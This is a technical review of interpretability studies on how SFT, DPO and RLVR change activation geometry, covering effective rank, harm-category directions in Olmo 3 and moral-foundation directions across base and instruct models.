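Li and colleagues studied Tülu 3.1 8B, a later version of Tülu 3 8B trained with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. To see what happens within the stages, they reran SFT and DPO with the published code and settings, saving checkpoints during both. They gave each checkpoint 15,000 passages of up to 512 tokens from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and recorded the last-layer activation at the last token of each passage. Effective rank rose steadily during SFT, kept rising during DPO and fell steadily during RLVR. They plot these changes but don't tabulate them.

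They had already seen such swings in pretraining, where effective rank dropped sharply at the start, grew two- to threefold, then declined again, all under a single loss. SFT uses the same loss, so the loss alone can't determine whether effective rank rises or falls. They reproduced the late decline in a small linear model only when some tokens were much more common than others and there were more tokens than dimensions. The direction of change in SFT may similarly depend on the data and the state of the model when SFT begins.

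For pretraining, Li and colleagues checked that the pattern holds across layers, datasets, passage lengths and numbers of passages. They report no such checks for post-training. They could not train large models with several random seeds, so their error bars come from repeating the measurement on subsets of the data.

Training the same model twice gives different internals, so reruns are needed to show how much of a change is noise. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B several times with different seeds. For each run, they used sparse autoencoders to list the 10,000 pairs of features most strongly active together. When they compared the base model's list with an SFT model's, about 6% of the pairs appeared in only one list. The figure was 3.4 to 3.8% between two SFT runs, so SFT had an effect well beyond the noise.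 For DPO, the change was 3.2 to 3.7%, barely more than the 2.9 to 3.3% between reruns. The change after a short reinforcement learning stage was indistinguishable from the difference between its reruns.

Chen and colleagues also applied the method to Tülu 3. The share of pairs in only one list was 33% between the base and SFT models and 20% between the SFT and DPO models. Between the DPO model and two RLVR runs trained from it, the share was 4% and 9%. The two runs differed from each other by 10%, more than either differed from the DPO model. This suggests that the RLVR result most needs a rerun, although the measure isn't effective rank. A steady decline over many checkpoints is more convincing than a single difference between two models, though a second run might decline by a different amount.

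### The contrastive reading of DPO

Li and colleagues explain the rise during DPO by comparing its loss with contrastive learning. Write $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ for the implicit rewards $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of the preferred and rejected answers. The loss for one pair is then

$$-\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)=-\log\frac{e^{\hat r_w}}{e^{\hat r_w}+e^{\hat r_l}}.$$

DPO's loss is contrastive, with one positive and one negative example. Image models such as SimCLR learn from a similar loss, which pulls together the representations of two altered copies of an image and pushes away those of other images. The effective rank of these representations tends to rise as the models learn more of the features that distinguish images, and Li and colleagues see the rise during DPO as similar.

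The algebra is correct, but the two losses compare different things. SimCLR scores pairs of images by the cosine similarity of their representations, and its negative examples are the other images in the batch. To lower the loss, the model has to spread the representations of unrelated images apart. DPO scores answers by their probabilities, and both answers belong to the same prompt, so its loss doesn't reward the model for giving different prompts different activations.

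The simplest case is a pair of one-token answers. Let $h$ be the last-layer activation for the prompt and $w_v$ the row of the output matrix that gives token $v$ its score $w_v\cdot h$. The softmax's normalising term is the same for both answers and cancels, so a small training step would ideally move $h$ by an amount proportional to

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)\,(w_{y_w}-w_{y_l}),$$

where $m_\theta$ is the margin defined earlier. If most pairs contrast the same two things, such as a polite opening and a curt one, then most activations move along the same direction. Moving some further than others adds variance there, which can lower effective rank. If the pairs contrast many different things, the activations move in many directions and effective rank is more likely to rise. The outcome depends on how varied the pairs are, and the contrastive form of the loss doesn't settle that. Training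 one SFT model on narrow pairs and another copy on varied pairs would test this.

Liu and colleagues argue from the same loss for nearly the opposite effect. They think preference optimisation increases anisotropy because it widens the margin between preferred and rejected answers. They give no figures for effective rank after DPO, so their study doesn't contradict the rise in Tülu 3.1.

### Win rates and repeated attempts

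Li and colleagues link higher effective rank to greater sensitivity to the fine-tuning data. They studied pretraining checkpoints of another model, OLMo 2 1B. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on about 161,000 answers from Anthropic-HH, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and separately on about 17,700 answers from AlpacaFarm, an instruction dataset. A language model then compared the two versions' answers on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark that favours training on AlpacaFarm. As pretraining went on, the effective rank of the checkpoints rose and the win rate of the Anthropic-HH versions fell from 14% to 9%.

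They conclude that models with more pretraining and higher effective rank depend more on the choice of fine-tuning data. They used five seeds, so the drop is probably not due to chance in a single run. However, longer pretraining changes much more than effective rank, and the AlpacaFarm versions may have improved faster. The experiment also compares base models with different effective ranks, so it doesn't test what happens when SFT itself raises effective rank.

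The evidence on RLVR is more direct. On AMC-23, a set of mathematics competition problems, Tülu 3.1 after 2,400 steps of RLVR did better than the DPO model at pass@16 but worse at pass@256. An intermediate RLVR checkpoint also did better than the final one at pass@256. RLVR made the model more reliable within a few attempts but less likely to find rare solutions, while its effective rank fell. Something in the training could have caused both changes, and Li and colleagues measured effective rank on web pages, not on the mathematics problems. They call their findings "primarily correlational".

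A fall in effective rank isn't always a bad sign, either. Across pretraining checkpoints of six models, accuracy on science questions tended to be higher when effective rank was lower, with correlations between −0.6 and −0.9.

### A chain of four SFT stages

Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether repeated post-training makes a model worse at learning the next task. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-1.5B and TinyLlama-1.1B and trained them with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). This method freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it:

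$$W+\Delta W,\qquad \Delta W=\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

$B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, so the correction can change a layer's output along at most $r$ directions. They set $r$ to 16 and the scaling constant $\alpha$ to 32.

Their main chain runs SFT on general instructions, then mathematics, then code, and finally refusals of unsafe requests. After each stage they measured the activations on their fixed set of 12,000 prompts and answers, which covers those four domains plus long reasoning and factual text. They also gave each checkpoint a small, fixed amount of training on a new task and recorded its score. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, with effective rank as a fraction of its maximum.

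| Checkpoint | Effective rank | Score on new task | Anisotropy | Update overlap | Score on trained domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.74 | 71.0 | 0.08 | – | 54.2 |
| General SFT | 0.71 | 69.4 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 62.8 |
| Mathematics SFT | 0.66 | 66.8 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 67.5 |
| Code SFT | 0.63 | 64.9 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 66.9 |
| Safety SFT | 0.58 | 60.7 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 70.1 |
| General refresh | 0.64 | 65.2 | 0.14 | 0.38 | not given |

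Effective rank falls at every SFT stage, while the score on the new task drops by about ten points. The score on the trained domain dips after code training, although Liu and colleagues write that it rises monotonically. Those scores also come from different tests, such as mathematics accuracy and refusal quality, so their trend means little.

### When reused directions lower effective rank

Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to the mechanism described earlier, in which successive stages push activations along the same few directions. Let $\bar H$ hold the activations of $n$ tokens before stage $t$ and $G$ the changes that the stage makes to them, both with the average row subtracted. The covariance matrix becomes

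$$\Sigma_t\approx\Sigma_{t-1}+\frac{1}{n-1}\left(\bar H^\top G+G^\top\bar H+G^\top G\right).$$

The last term always adds variance. Suppose there are ten directions with variance 1, and each of four stages adds variance 1 to one of them. Effective rank falls from 10 to 7.9 if all four stages add to the same direction, but only to 9.4 if each adds to a different one.

Real activations don't start out so even, and then the same process can raise effective rank. Let $R$ be the effective rank before the change and $p_i$ the share of the variance along direction $i$. If the change is unrelated to the existing activations, the two middle terms vanish. Differentiating the formula for effective rank then shows that a little extra variance along direction $i$ raises it when

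$$p_i<\frac{1}{R}$$

and lowers it when $p_i$ is larger. The starting model in the table has an effective rank of about 1,137 out of 1,536, so the threshold is 0.09% of the total variance. A stage that strengthens a weak direction raises effective rank, and later stages that keep strengthening it eventually lower it. The participation ratio follows the same rule with its own value in place of $R$. Reuse of directions is therefore compatible with both a rise during one broad stage and a fall over a long chain.

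The update overlap in the table is meant to detect such reuse. For stages $t$ and $s$ it is

$$\Omega(t,s)=\frac{1}{k}\left\|Q_t^\top Q_s\right\|_F^2,$$

where the columns of $Q_t$ are the $k$ perpendicular directions along which the correction from stage $t$ changes a layer's output most. The score is 1 if both stages use the same $k$-dimensional space and 0 if their spaces are at right angles. Two perpendicular planes in three dimensions share one line and score 0.5. Random 16-dimensional spaces in 1,536 dimensions score about 0.01, so 0.51 would indicate heavy reuse. However, the score ignores the sign of an update. A stage that exactly undoes the one before it has an overlap of 1 but restores the original covariance.

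Liu and colleagues estimate that learning a task that depends on direction $v$ takes a number of examples proportional to $1/\sigma_v^2$, where $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance along $v$. Halving the variance would double the number of examples. But in their account of narrowing, variance grows along the dominant directions while $\sigma_v^2$ stays the same, so effective rank can fall without making the task harder to learn. The normalisation steps inside a language model might fill this gap in the argument, because they rescale each activation to a standard size, so growth along a few directions shrinks the rest.

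### Which claims have numbers behind them

Liu and colleagues describe a careful design, with three seeds for the core runs, different stage orders, and controls trained on the same number of tokens. For much of this design, they report no results or show them only in plots.

| Claim | Evidence given | Evidence missing |
|---|---|---|
| SFT stages lower effective rank | One value per checkpoint for Qwen2.5-1.5B, plots for other models | The layer, the spread between seeds, results of the equal-token controls |
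| Lower effective rank predicts worse learning | Average scores over three seeds for five models, a plot | Regression coefficients and confidence intervals |
| Preference optimisation increases anisotropy | A heatmap | Figures for each stage |
| LoRA does not cause the effect | A plan for a full fine-tuning run | Its results |
| The remedies help | Figures for one remedy, plots for the others | The safety score after the remedy |

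Equal-token controls are especially important here because every measure in the main table moves in step with the number of training stages. The five checkpoints therefore can't show whether effective rank predicts learning better than the amount of training does. Liu and colleagues propose a regression that would account for this, but they don't report its coefficients.

It is also unclear how Liu and colleagues obtained a value as high as 0.74. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) examined 25 models and found that very few directions hold 90 to 95% of the variance in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 models. The cause is a few entries with huge values, which reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. Suppose ten directions share 90% of the variance equally and the other 1,526 share the rest equally. Effective rank is then about 23, or 0.015 of the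 maximum. A value of 0.74 is possible only if it comes from other layers or if Liu and colleagues removed or rescaled the extreme values, and they explain neither.

Two smaller details are also unclear. The overlap score compares two stages, yet the table has a value of 0.24 for the first stage, which has no predecessor. The table also doesn't show whether anisotropy was measured before or after subtracting the average activation. After subtraction, the average cosine is usually close to zero, so 0.19 probably comes from raw activations. If so, a shift common to all texts could produce the rise from 0.08 to 0.19, because the length of the average activation would only need to grow from about 0.3 to 0.5 times the typical distance of activations from that average.

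The decline in effective rank could still be real, and SFT with LoRA did have a detectable effect in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. But the decline is reported without layers, seeds or controls, so it is weaker evidence than the Tülu 3.1 curve, which itself has no reruns or tabulated values.

### Proposed remedies

Liu and colleagues give figures for one remedy, a refresh, which is a short extra stage of training on general instructions. After safety training, the refresh recovered 0.06 of the 0.16 lost in effective rank and 4.5 of the 10.3 points lost on the new task. CKA similarity to the starting model also rose from 0.72 to 0.78, so the refresh partly returned the activations to their earlier state. It may also have undone some of the safety training, but Liu and colleagues give no safety score after the refresh.

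Replay mixes general or earlier data into each stage and acts during training rather than afterwards. In the linear account, more varied examples move activations along more directions, so the variance is less concentrated in a few of them. If the total number of tokens is fixed, replay leaves fewer for the target task.

A diversity penalty acts on the activations directly. For $m$ centred activations $\tilde h_i$ in a batch, it adds a multiple of

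$$\mathcal{L}_{\cos}=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\cos^2(\tilde h_i,\tilde h_j)$$

to the loss. For a large batch, this is almost exactly 1 divided by the participation ratio of the activations after scaling each to length 1. Training with the penalty will therefore raise that measure of diversity almost automatically, which is no evidence that it helps. Better learning of new tasks without a loss on the target task would be evidence. The penalty could also push apart two texts on the same topic, since it takes no account of what they mean.

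The last proposal penalises overlap between the current LoRA update and earlier ones, which may force the update into directions less useful for the task. Liu and colleagues compare it with raising the LoRA rank, because a benefit could come from extra capacity. They show the effects of these three remedies only in plots.

### What could explain the opposite signs

The two studies differ in almost every respect, so no single difference can be isolated from their results.

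| | Li and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Tülu 3.1 8B | Mainly 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters |
| Weights trained | All | LoRA corrections of rank 16 |
| Order of stages | One broad SFT stage, DPO, RLVR | General, mathematics, code and safety SFT in the main chain |
| Tokens | Last token of each passage | Tokens throughout prompts and answers |
| Layers | Last | Several, but not specified for the main table |
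| Text | 15,000 passages from web pages | 12,000 prompts and answers from six domains |
| Effective rank during SFT | Rises | Falls |

The most important difference between the two studies is probably the data and order of the training stages. Tülu 3.1 is trained on a broad mixture in a single SFT stage, while the small models are trained on one domain after another. Their closest match to Tülu's SFT stage is the general SFT stage, which lowers effective rank only from 0.74 to 0.71, less than a fifth of the total decline. Most of the decline comes from later, narrower stages that have no counterpart in Tülu 3.1. Training one model on the four datasets in sequence and another on the same data mixed together would show how much the sequencing matters.

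The choice of text could determine whether effective rank rises or falls, even within one model. The prompts and answers resemble post-training data, and SFT may teach a model to process such text more uniformly. Web pages are mostly unlike that data, so their activations could spread out at the same time. The choice of tokens could add to the disagreement. Liu and colleagues report that safety training concentrates the representations late in an answer, and measuring the last token of a web passage wouldn't detect that.

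Effective rank also depends on which layer is measured. Liu and colleagues found the strongest narrowing in the middle and late layers. Li and Subramani found that the number of directions needed to cover most of the variance collapses in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 and grows again near the end, but declines gradually in Llama. Differences between layers or model families can therefore be larger than any change due to post-training.

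LoRA is a weaker explanation than its full name, low-rank adaptation, suggests. In each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, two of the matrices that LoRA corrects write directly into the activation passed to the next layer. At 16 directions per matrix, the corrections across all layers could reach 896 of the 1,536 dimensions, so LoRA doesn't confine the changes to a handful of directions, although it may still favour fewer than full training would. Model size is also unlikely to explain everything, because Liu and colleagues report narrowing in Qwen2.5-7B as well, though less of it.

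*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) adds a comparison that shows no consistent change. The participation ratio near the point of prediction ranged from 2.89 to 7.21 in eight base models and from 3.60 to 5.00 in instruct models. The paper attributes these low values to the architecture because they are present before instruction tuning.

The two studies conflict only over SFT, because the chain has no RLVR stage and no tabulated effective rank after DPO. The most direct way to resolve the conflict would be to measure effective rank at every layer for both sets of checkpoints on both sets of texts, which would require no new training.

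### Too coarse for particular concepts

Neither study computed a direction for any concept. Liu and colleagues report, without giving figures, that mathematics and code training preserve or improve how well a probe can separate their six domains in some layers. But telling mathematics from code is much easier than telling theft from deceit.

Effective rank would also barely change if concepts merged. Suppose the directions for seven concepts merged into one, and each had held a typical share of the variance. The model would lose about six of its 1,137 effective dimensions, which would lower the normalised value by 0.004, whereas each SFT stage in the chain lowered it by 0.03 to 0.05. The other changes would hide the merger, so finding it requires comparing the directions themselves.

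## Seven kinds of harm followed through the training of Olmo 3

In an exploratory study published in June 2026, Maruyama and Pace compared the directions for seven kinds of harm throughout the training of Olmo 3 7B. They found that all seven directions turn sharply at SFT and that two move somewhat closer to the rest, but the seven never merge into a single harm direction.

### Directions at 39 checkpoints

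Of the 39 checkpoints, 28 come from the main stage of pretraining and seven from the two shorter stages that follow it. The other four are the finished base model and the models after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The main stage runs to about 1.41 million steps, according to *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), but its last checkpoint is at step 900,000. More than a third of the stage has no checkpoints, so a gradual change during that time could look like a sudden jump.

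Maruyama and Pace took harmful prompts from the seven most common categories in BeaverTails, a dataset sorted by kind of harm: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. They used the same harmless prompts, from Alpaca, for every category and checkpoint. Each category's direction is its average activation minus the Alpaca average, at layer 15 of 32. They used 1,000 prompts per category to compute the direction and up to 150 to test it. They also computed a general harm direction from an equal mixture of the seven categories.

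They chose layer 15 because general harm was easiest to detect there in the final Instruct model. They don't say which token they measured or whether the post-trained checkpoints received the chat template, and either could affect the directions. With 1,000 prompts in each set, sampling noise should add very little to the cosines, but the shared Alpaca average could still make the categories look alike.

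### A large turn and a partial convergence

Maruyama and Pace first compared each direction with itself at other checkpoints using cosine similarity, which they plot without giving values. Each direction stays fairly stable within three periods: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining up to the base model, and post-training. The largest change comes between the base model and SFT, and it persists through DPO and reinforcement learning. If the SFT checkpoint belongs to the Instruct line, this step covers both rounds of SFT, so a large change is not surprising.

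A lack of safety data does not explain the stability during DPO. The dataset sizes that Ettinger and colleagues list imply that safety prompts make up about 5% of the second SFT round and 10% of the DPO pairs. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* reports that safety-related values rise during SFT and fall during DPO. The fall is mostly because the model refuses less. The harm directions stay the same while refusals fall, which is consistent with *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*.

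The directions can all change without converging. If SFT rotated the whole activation space, each direction would turn but the angles between them would stay the same. Adding one vector $g$ to every direction would also turn them, and would bring them closer together. In the earlier example, where the shared feature is half as long as the specific parts, adding it turns each direction by about 27 degrees.

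The categories therefore have to be compared with each other. Their cosines with general harm change sharply in the first thousand steps and then stay broadly stable. Violence and non-violent crime are closest to general harm, often together with financial crime and drug abuse. Discrimination is further away, followed by hate speech and then privacy. The main exception to this stability is SFT, when privacy and hate speech move somewhat closer to general harm but remain further from it than the other categories.

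Comparing the categories in pairs gives a similar result. Drug abuse, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence form a fairly tight group, while privacy remains separate even in the final model. In an earlier draft, Maruyama and Pace write that privacy becomes "somewhat more integrated" with the other categories around post-training, but they report nothing similar for hate speech. Only one of the six checkpoints compared, the final Instruct model, has had any post-training, so the comparison can't show which stage caused the change.

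The comparison with general harm is imperfect because the general direction is the average of the seven category directions, so a category's cosine with it depends partly on the length of that category's direction. Seven directions of equal length at right angles to each other would each have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{7}$, or 0.38, with their average. If the privacy direction then became 50% longer, its cosine with the average would rise to 0.52 without any two categories moving closer together. According to the earlier draft, the lengths of the privacy and hate speech directions deviate somewhat from the common pattern, so their apparent convergence could partly reflect a change in length.

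### Why the categories change together

All seven categories change together. Their directions turn at the same checkpoints, their test scores follow nearly the same curves, and their lengths change early and then settle into a narrow range. If the model had learned about each kind of harm separately, fraud and hate speech, for example, would probably have changed at different times.

Some of this agreement could come from the Alpaca average, since any movement in it affects all seven directions. But Maruyama and Pace also tracked the averages before subtraction, and all seven harmful averages and the harmless one move most at the same checkpoints. The scatter of prompts around each average also shrinks by several orders of magnitude during pretraining, similarly for harmful and harmless prompts.

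Ordinary instructions go through the same changes, so Maruyama and Pace conclude that training mostly reorganises the whole activation space and that the harm directions move with it. The evidence for this is good, especially in pretraining, but it can't show whether SFT rotated the space or added a shared feature, since both would affect all seven categories at once. Maruyama and Pace list a global rotation as an open question.

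### High scores from an untrained model

To check that the directions represent harm, Maruyama and Pace measured how well they separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, using the AUC, for which 0.5 is no better than guessing. On new prompts from the same datasets, the AUC was already about 0.9 or higher at the first checkpoint, when the model's weights were still random.

An untrained model can't represent harm, but it still turns each token into a particular vector, so two sets of prompts with different vocabulary have different average activations. To find out how much such cues matter, Maruyama and Pace repeated the test with three other sets of prompts.

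| Test prompts | Cues besides harmful meaning | AUC in the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the same datasets | Vocabulary and sentence form | About 0.9 or higher |
| Prompts rewritten in other words | Mostly sentence form | 0.6 to 0.8 for some categories, near 1 for violence and privacy |
| Harmful prompts and harmless copies with the same structure | Few | About 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Harmful prompts and paraphrased harmless copies | Sentence form | Higher again |

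The last two sets come from *False Sense of Security* (2025). Wang, Wei and colleagues made the harmless copies by replacing the harmful content and keeping the grammar, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained a classifier on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using harmful prompts from the AdvBench dataset and harmless ones from Alpaca. It classified only 21% of the harmless AdvBench copies as harmless. This rose to 96% after they paraphrased the copies to change the sentence form.

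AdvBench prompts end with a full stop and Alpaca prompts usually don't, so a classifier that looks only at the final character separates them almost perfectly (Llorente-Saguer, 2026, *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*).

When Maruyama and Pace assigned the labels "safe" and "unsafe" at random, the average AUC over 20 runs was 0.51, but individual runs at late checkpoints could score very high or very low by chance. They also tested a direction for truthfulness, which started with a much lower AUC and improved during pretraining, so high scores in an untrained model aren't inevitable.

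The geometric pattern, with privacy as an outlier, already appears in the untrained model, where it can only come from the wording of the prompts. But the prompts are the same before and after SFT, so wording alone can't explain why privacy and hate speech moved closer to general harm during SFT. SFT must have changed how the model represents the prompts, although not necessarily how it represents harm.

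### Steering with the directions

Maruyama and Pace also added the directions to the final Instruct model's activations and measured how often it refused. Directions from the earliest checkpoints disrupted its answers. Those from later in pretraining changed the refusal rate modestly and in the expected way, and those from after post-training changed it much more. The later directions therefore capture something that influences the model's behaviour, although refusal is only an indirect measure of harmfulness.

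The steered model is post-trained, so directions from the same model or a close relative should fit its activation space better. The stronger effect of the post-training directions therefore doesn't show that post-training unified the representation of harm.

### Testing the shared feature hypothesis

The shared feature hypothesis appears to fit this case badly, because only two of the seven categories moved noticeably closer to general harm. However, adding the same feature to all seven could produce this result. Suppose a category's direction has a part of length $a$ along general harm and a specific part of length 1 at right angles to it. Its cosine with general harm is then

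$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+1}}.$$

If $a$ rises from 2 to 2.5, the cosine goes from 0.89 to 0.93. If it rises from 0.5 to 1, the cosine goes from 0.45 to 0.71. The same addition could therefore be barely visible for violence and obvious for privacy. Discrimination starts in between, so its cosine should also have risen a little, but Maruyama and Pace report no rise.

The lengths are some evidence against a large shared feature. In the example, the two directions become 20% and 26% longer, while Maruyama and Pace found only minor changes in length between the later phases of training. But a general reduction in the scale of the activations could have hidden such an increase.

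The common baseline is a more serious problem because its effect can look like a shared feature. SFT trains the model on instructions much like those in Alpaca, so it could easily move the Alpaca average more than the harmful averages. That shift alone could bring the directions closer together.

*Death by a Thousand Directions* shows that directions can look very similar when they share a baseline. In all but one layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of the paper's 55 probe directions. If all pairs were equally similar, their cosine would be about 0.95. The 55 categories include tax planning, which isn't really a kind of harm, so the common direction probably reflects differences between the two datasets as well as harm.

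Khindkar and Povarova (2026) tried to rule out this effect in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, but their test does not do so. They studied how Gemma 2 9B represents harmful requests and questions about itself. They measured a direction for each category against the same baseline of ordinary questions, and the cosine between the two directions was 0.25. They then trained a classifier to separate the two categories without the baseline. It made no errors in cross-validation, and the ordinary questions lay about midway between the categories. This shows that the categories are distinct, but not that the cosine is free of baseline effects. The neutral average also lies midway between the other two in the earlier example of theft and deceit, where the baseline alone produces a cosine of 0.5.

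### Limits of one layer and one model

The results might differ at layers other than layer 15. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) compares self-harm directions across the layers of four models. Directions in neighbouring layers have cosines of 0.76 to 0.92, but cosines between directions in the first and last thirds of a model are only 0.14 to 0.38. The directions for different harms could therefore be distinct at layer 15 and converge later. And because layer 15 was the best layer in the Instruct model, the base model might represent harm more clearly at another layer.

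The choice of tokens can matter just as much. Llorente-Saguer computed harm directions at the same layer, once from the last token and once from the largest value of each entry across all tokens. The two directions were about 73 degrees apart.

Olmo 3 may also be unusual in how far its harm directions turn during post-training. Llorente-Saguer used the second method to compare small base and instruct models from four families, and found that the directions turned far in some families but not in others. The angle between the base and instruct directions was 17 degrees in Qwen3.5, 18 in Qwen2.5, 39 in Llama 3.2 and 73 in Gemma 3.

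### How to settle the question

Maruyama and Pace released the averages and directions for every checkpoint, so anyone can check several explanations without running the model. The table shows what should change between the base model and SFT under each explanation, after correcting for any overall change in scale. This assumes that any added vector is at right angles to the existing directions and that the parts specific to each category are unrelated.

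| What SFT did | Dot products between categories | Squared lengths | Distances between category averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated the whole space | No change | No change | No change |
| Added a shared feature | All rise equally | Rise by the same amount | No change |
| Moved the Alpaca average | All rise equally | Rise by the same amount | No change |
| Shrank the specific parts | No change | Fall | Shrink |

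If all the dot products and lengths stay the same, a rotation can account for the entire change. A linear map from the old directions to the new ones would be much weaker evidence, because such a map exists for any two sets of seven independent directions.

The released data show only how harmful and harmless prompts move relative to each other, so they can't distinguish a shared feature from a shift in the average of the harmless Alpaca prompts. Telling these apart requires new harmless prompts, which could be built using the method in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar topic and form, such as plans for growing illegal cannabis and plans for growing heirloom tomatoes. They used 100 pairs in each of 11 categories, then removed the general harm direction from each category's direction.

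When Park and colleagues added the remainder for hate, harassment and violence, or for adult content, to three instruct models, the models became much more likely to judge harmless requests as harmful. The remainders for most other categories had weaker effects. These category-specific remainders can therefore carry information about harm as well as topic. Adding them also usually increased the similarity to general harm in later layers, which is another reason to measure more than one layer.

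Repeating the Olmo 3 comparison with matched prompts would show whether the Alpaca baseline made privacy and hate speech move closer to the other categories in this model. If they still moved closer, researchers could estimate the shared feature as the average change in the other five directions at SFT and subtract it from these two. The convergence should then disappear if a shared feature caused it, but not if SFT changed privacy and hate speech in ways specific to them.

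Park and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one. A base model may not refuse reliably, so every checkpoint should instead receive the same pairs, regardless of how it responds.

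## Moral, political and everyday concepts in base and instruct models

Post-training teaches models to refuse many harmful requests, so the harm categories in Olmo 3 may not be typical of other concepts. Three studies from 2026 cover moral values, party politics and a list of more than a thousand concepts that includes honesty, humour and punctuality. All three include Llama 3.1 8B, in which post-training made one moral concept easier to detect, narrowed the range of political scores and turned concept directions only slightly on average.

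### Directions for five moral foundations

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compares the base and instruct versions of seven models: Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B), Qwen3 30B and Mistral 7B. It uses moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgement rests on several distinct concerns, and studies five of them: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A rival theory reduces all moral judgement to perceived harm. If that theory described a model's representations, the directions representing the five concerns would largely coincide.

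For each foundation, the study used about 200 one-sentence scenes, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a play. Some came from a published psychology set, and GPT-5 mini wrote the rest. A sixth set describes breaches of convention and serves as the social norm baseline. Each foundation's direction is the average last-token activation on its scenes minus the average on the social norm scenes. This baseline matches the moral scenes in form and length, unlike the Alpaca baseline used for harmful prompts in the Olmo 3 study, but all five directions still share it.

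They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had sorted by moral foundation. A post's score is the dot product of its activation with the direction scaled to length 1. If the direction for care represents that concept, posts about care should score higher on it than posts without moral content.

### A distance between two sets of scores

To compare the two groups of posts, Yu and colleagues used the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that scores have to move to turn one set into the other. For two sets of equal size, one sorts both, pairs the scores in order and averages the gaps. Suppose three posts about care score 2, 4 and 6, and three baseline posts score 1, 3 and 5. Each gap is 1, so the distance is 1. The standardised version divides this by the pooled standard deviation within the groups, which is 2 here:

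$$\widetilde W_1=\frac{W_1}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}=\frac{1}{2}=0.5.$$

Separation is the distance between the mean scores for care and the baseline, divided by the standard deviation within each group. If the distance is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, the separation is 0.5. Doubling every score doubles both the distance and the standard deviation, so the separation stays at 0.5. This matters because the scale of activations varies greatly between models. But if the scores become 1, 4 and 7 for care and 0, 3 and 6 for the baseline, the distance is still 1 while the standard deviation is 3, so the separation falls to 0.33. A smaller separation can therefore mean that the group means moved closer together or that the scores within each group became more spread out.

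The distance also depends on how scores are distributed within each group. Scores of 1, 3 and 5 have the same average as scores of 2, 3 and 4, but the distance between the two sets is 0.67. As a check, Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison between base and instruct models with Cohen's d, which compares the groups' averages. Both measures changed in the same direction in 34 of 35 cases.

### Where post-training widened or narrowed the separation

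All five directions already separated the posts in all seven base models, with values from 0.16 to 0.71, so the moral structure comes from pretraining. But the separation is modest. Even the strongest base model, Qwen2.5 7B, averages 0.59 over the five foundations, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.66.

The table shows how these values changed after post-training.

| Model | Change in separation from the baseline |
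|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Care widens by 0.35 |
| Mistral 7B | Sanctity widens by 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No foundation changes by more than 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | All five narrow, by 0.09 to 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, Qwen3 30B | Milder changes, mostly narrowing |

Yu and colleagues call the effect selective because its direction and size depend on the model family and the moral foundation, and because post-training rearranged an existing structure instead of creating one. Results also differ within one family. For example, care widened far more in Llama 3.1 8B than in the 70B model.

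The widening is more certain than the narrowing. The paper measured each change at the layer where the base model separated the posts best, which can look like a decline if the instruct model's best layer is a different one. The highest value across many layers is also partly due to chance, so the value at that layer would tend to fall even if nothing had changed. When the paper compared each model's highest value at any layer, the Llama and Mistral instruct models still scored higher than their base models, but the Qwen2.5 instruct models were only "lower or comparable".

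Steering experiments show the same split between model families. Yu and colleagues added the directions to the models' activations and measured how strongly the answers to a moral questionnaire responded. The response rose from 0.41 in the base model to 1.42 in the instruct model for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.13 to 2.62 for Mistral 7B. For the four Qwen models, the response was two to four times as strong in the base version as in the instruct version.

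The paper also reports that the sparse autoencoder features closest to the moral directions skew towards fairness and loyalty in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but towards care and sanctity in the instruct version. This is weaker evidence, because the two versions had different autoencoders trained on different text.

### Loyalty and authority were already close

To test whether two foundations had merged, Yu and colleagues also computed a direction from each foundation to each of the others and measured how well it distinguishes posts about one from posts about the other. Separation from a baseline can't show this, since both foundations could move away from the baseline together. The pairwise directions don't use the social norm scenes, so a shared baseline can't distort them.

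Loyalty and authority are nearly indistinguishable by this measure in all 14 models. The values range from 0.06 in Mistral 7B Instruct, barely better than guessing, to 0.27 in Qwen2.5 32B Instruct. Sanctity is distinct in 12 of the 14 models. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, the value is 0.82 between sanctity and authority but 0.07 between loyalty and authority.

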